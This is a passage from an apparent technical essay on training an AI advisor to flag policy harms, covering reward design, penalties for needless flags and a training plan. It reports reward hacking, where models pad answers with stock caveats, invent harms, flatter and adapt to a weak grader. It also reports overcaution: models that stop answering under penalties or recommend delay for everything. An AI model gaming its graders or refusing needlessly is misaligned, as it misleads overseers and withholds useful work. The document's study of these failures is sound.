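A model can also learn from how events turn out. It gives a probability, somebody later records what happened, and the Brier score becomes the reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events, and these models beat the leading reasoning models of the time on accuracy and calibration. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in Brier score from such training at 5–10%.

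More recently, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model on more than 2,100 resolved questions and let it search for evidence published before each question's cutoff date. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, where lower is better. That difference is too small to mean anything, but the small model cost about a twentieth as much. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leakage by storing predictions about events that have not happened yet and training on them once the outcomes are known.

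The main limitation is that somebody else writes the questions, so a model can learn to estimate the chance of more than 50 insulation fires without learning to identify fires as a possible consequence. To avoid a long wait for results, a government could start with questions about installers' prices, applications and first inspections.

The training can also distort the model's probabilities. Long training on outcomes risks pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100%, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. *AlphaBet* (2026) notes that even when a scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, the way the training algorithm processes the scores can remove that incentive.

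### Pairs in which the better answer does less

Preference training needs pairs of answers, and a developer can include pairs in which the better answer is shorter or less ambitious. For example, if an electrician has already disconnected every house, the better answer leaves out the warning about live wiring. If the region has few inspectors, the better answer recommends a staged rollout instead of the full proposal. But if an earlier scheme showed that new crews do sound work, the better answer recommends the full proposal. Without pairs of this last kind, the model would learn to always recommend the less ambitious option.

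This route has the least direct evidence, and the closest evidence comes from testing models rather than training them. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) asked models to check 48 flawed trading strategies and 48 sound ones. Given an open-ended request to audit the code, a model caught 35 of the flaws but also raised needless concerns about 45 of the sound strategies. When the prompt allowed that a strategy might be sound, the DeepSeek model caught every flaw and raised no false alarms. A test that includes only flawed cases can therefore miss a serious false-alarm problem. Changing the prompt may fix much of that problem, so developers should try it before paying for training.

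### A reward that charges for needless flags

Suppose a developer has case records from retrospectives and wants to turn them into a reward. A simple version is

reward = S − λU

where S is the total severity of the documented harms that the answer names, U is the number of flags that match nothing, and λ is the penalty for each of those. Take the earlier example of a retrospective with five harms, whose weights add up to 11. One answer gave 40 flags and matched all five harms, so it scores 11 − 35λ. A more selective answer gave eight flags and matched harms with a total weight of 7, so it scores 7 − 5λ. They are equal when

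11 − 35λ = 7 − 5λ, so λ = 4 / 30 = 0.13

Above 0.13, the selective answer wins. Above 11 / 35, or 0.31, warning about everything is worse than saying nothing, which scores zero.

The penalty also sets how likely a harm must be before it is worth mentioning. If a flag has probability p of matching a harm of severity s, it pays when

p × s − λ × (1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (s + λ)

| Penalty λ | 40 flags | 8 flags | Lowest p worth flagging, severity 5 | Lowest p worth flagging, severity 1 |
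|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 7 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6 | 4% | 17% |
| 0.5 | −6.5 | 4.5 | 9% | 33% |
| 2 | −59 | −3 | 29% | 67% |

At a penalty of 2, even the selective answer scores lower than one that flags nothing. Training would also reward the model for leaving out serious risks. At the Australian rate, for example, insulating 25,000 homes carries about a 9% chance of at least one death, far below the 29% threshold for flagging. A penalty of about 0.2 works well in this example, but the right value depends on the weights and on how much of the reader's attention a needless flag takes.

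*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) compares models trained to judge computer programs, with and without a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a faulty one. The penalty raised the precision of their acceptances from 83.7% to 86.7%, but it also reduced the share of correct programs they accepted from 80.3% to 69.0%.

The developer should penalize only flags that experts reject, so that the model doesn't learn to drop sound warnings that no inquiry recorded. If experts accept three of the selective answer's five unmatched flags, its score at λ = 0.2 rises from 6 to 6.6.

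### When a penalty silences the model

An ideal learner would follow the threshold, but a language model in training may not. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on factual questions, with 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The mix included enough hard questions that answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training steps, the model had almost stopped answering, even on a set of 500 easier questions, although it still got at least 94% of those right when forced to answer. The average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training chart looks like progress. A larger model recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

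*KARL* (2026) reports a similar early collapse with fixed penalties. A list of flags is less all-or-nothing than a refusal to answer, so an advisor may be less prone to this collapse. Still, a developer should watch the number of flags as well as the reward.

Che and colleagues solve the problem by making the model always answer and state its confidence, then applying the threshold only when someone uses the model. An advisor could likewise list every candidate harm with a probability, and a separate rule could choose which ones the official sees. If training scored only the probabilities, a model could gain by answering hard questions badly and honestly reporting low confidence, so the reward for finding the right answer has to be large enough to outweigh that gain.

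A common step in training can also cancel the penalty. Many training algorithms sample several answers to the same request, subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation. If half the answers earn 1 and half earn −0.2, the results are +1 and −1. They are the same if the rewards are 1 and −2, so making the penalty ten times larger has no effect. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by leaving out the division and limiting the size of extreme penalties. Users could then tell the model how sure it had to be before answering. As that target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 68% to 81%. A similar setting would let an official ask for only the more likely harms.

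### How the training can go wrong

Stock caveats are the easiest way for a model to earn a reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in their medical and science rubrics rewarded answers for containing something. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a rubric item that rewards advice to see a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy by adding the same sentence to every answer. A tester can detect stock caveats by moving the insulation warnings into a plan for school meals and checking whether they still fit.

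Invented harms come from the same imbalance. After a model was trained with a strong grader, judges who used the rubrics preferred its answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were longer and contained more false claims. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier research in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided people but also made some up. An advisor with this fault flags harms in the control cases, where the feared harm did not appear.

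Asking for a mechanism and a remedy with each flag may also add a few false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), all six models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix the fault, an estimated two extra per 100 programs. But when the program was faulty, 93.1% of the fixes passed its tests. A few more false alarms seem acceptable in exchange for warnings that somebody can act on.

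A model may also learn to give accurate warnings that never change its recommendation, because the reward above is the same whether or not they do. To check for this, the tester can rewrite a case so that a serious harm is certain, then see whether the advisor picks a different option. If it recommends the full proposal in both versions, the warnings aren't affecting its recommendation. Giving part of the reward for a suitable change to the plan should help.

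The opposite fault is timidity, where the advisor recommends a pilot or a delay for everything, perhaps because every training pair favored the cautious answer. Its warnings may all be sound, so recall and precision won't reveal the problem. The problem shows up in cases where the full policy worked and waiting would have left people worse off.

The hardest failure to see is a model that has adapted to its grader. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with a weak grader and checked the results with three stronger ones. In medicine, the share of newly earned credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. When the training grader was strong, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The graders often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that were on topic but missed the point, as a careless grader might accept "quality issues" for damp.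 *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists flattery, self-praise and length as tricks. The sign of this failure is a score that keeps rising with the training grader while a different grader, or a panel of experts, finds no improvement.

### A minimal training plan

A small team could start with about 120 case records, at least a third of them controls, and take these steps:

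1. **Split the cases before doing anything else.** Use 60 for training, 20 for adjusting the settings and 40 for the final test. Every document about one policy goes in the same group, and so do close relatives. If the Australian inquest is in the training set, the Royal Commission's report can't be in the test.
2. **Try a prompt first.** Ask the untrained model to search for harms, work out several sizes of the policy and say so when no warning is needed. Training has to beat this version to be worth its cost.
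3. **Teach the reasons.** Write a few pages on what makes a flag useful and why, then train the model on documents that discuss them and on advice that follows them.
4. **Add balanced pairs.** Write each training case in a dangerous version and a safe one. Include pairs in which the full proposal is the better choice.
5. **Train with the reward.** Have the model list candidate harms with probabilities, and reward both the matches and the accuracy of the probabilities. Start with a penalty of about 0.2 for each rejected flag and adjust it on the 20 cases set aside for this.
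6. **Check with a different grader.** At regular intervals, have another model and a few specialists read a sample of answers. Stop when the training score rises and theirs doesn't.
7. **Run the final test once.** Give the 40 unseen cases to the trained advisor and to the prompted model from step 2, starting with requests that mention no risks.

Both versions started with the same knowledge, so leakage affects both scores, and the difference between them is more informative than either score alone. If the team adjusts the penalty after seeing the results, those 40 cases become part of the training, and the team will need new ones for the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations much like their test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without a matching improvement elsewhere. To guard against this, the team can draw all the training cases from housing and health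 and keep the ecological ones for the test.
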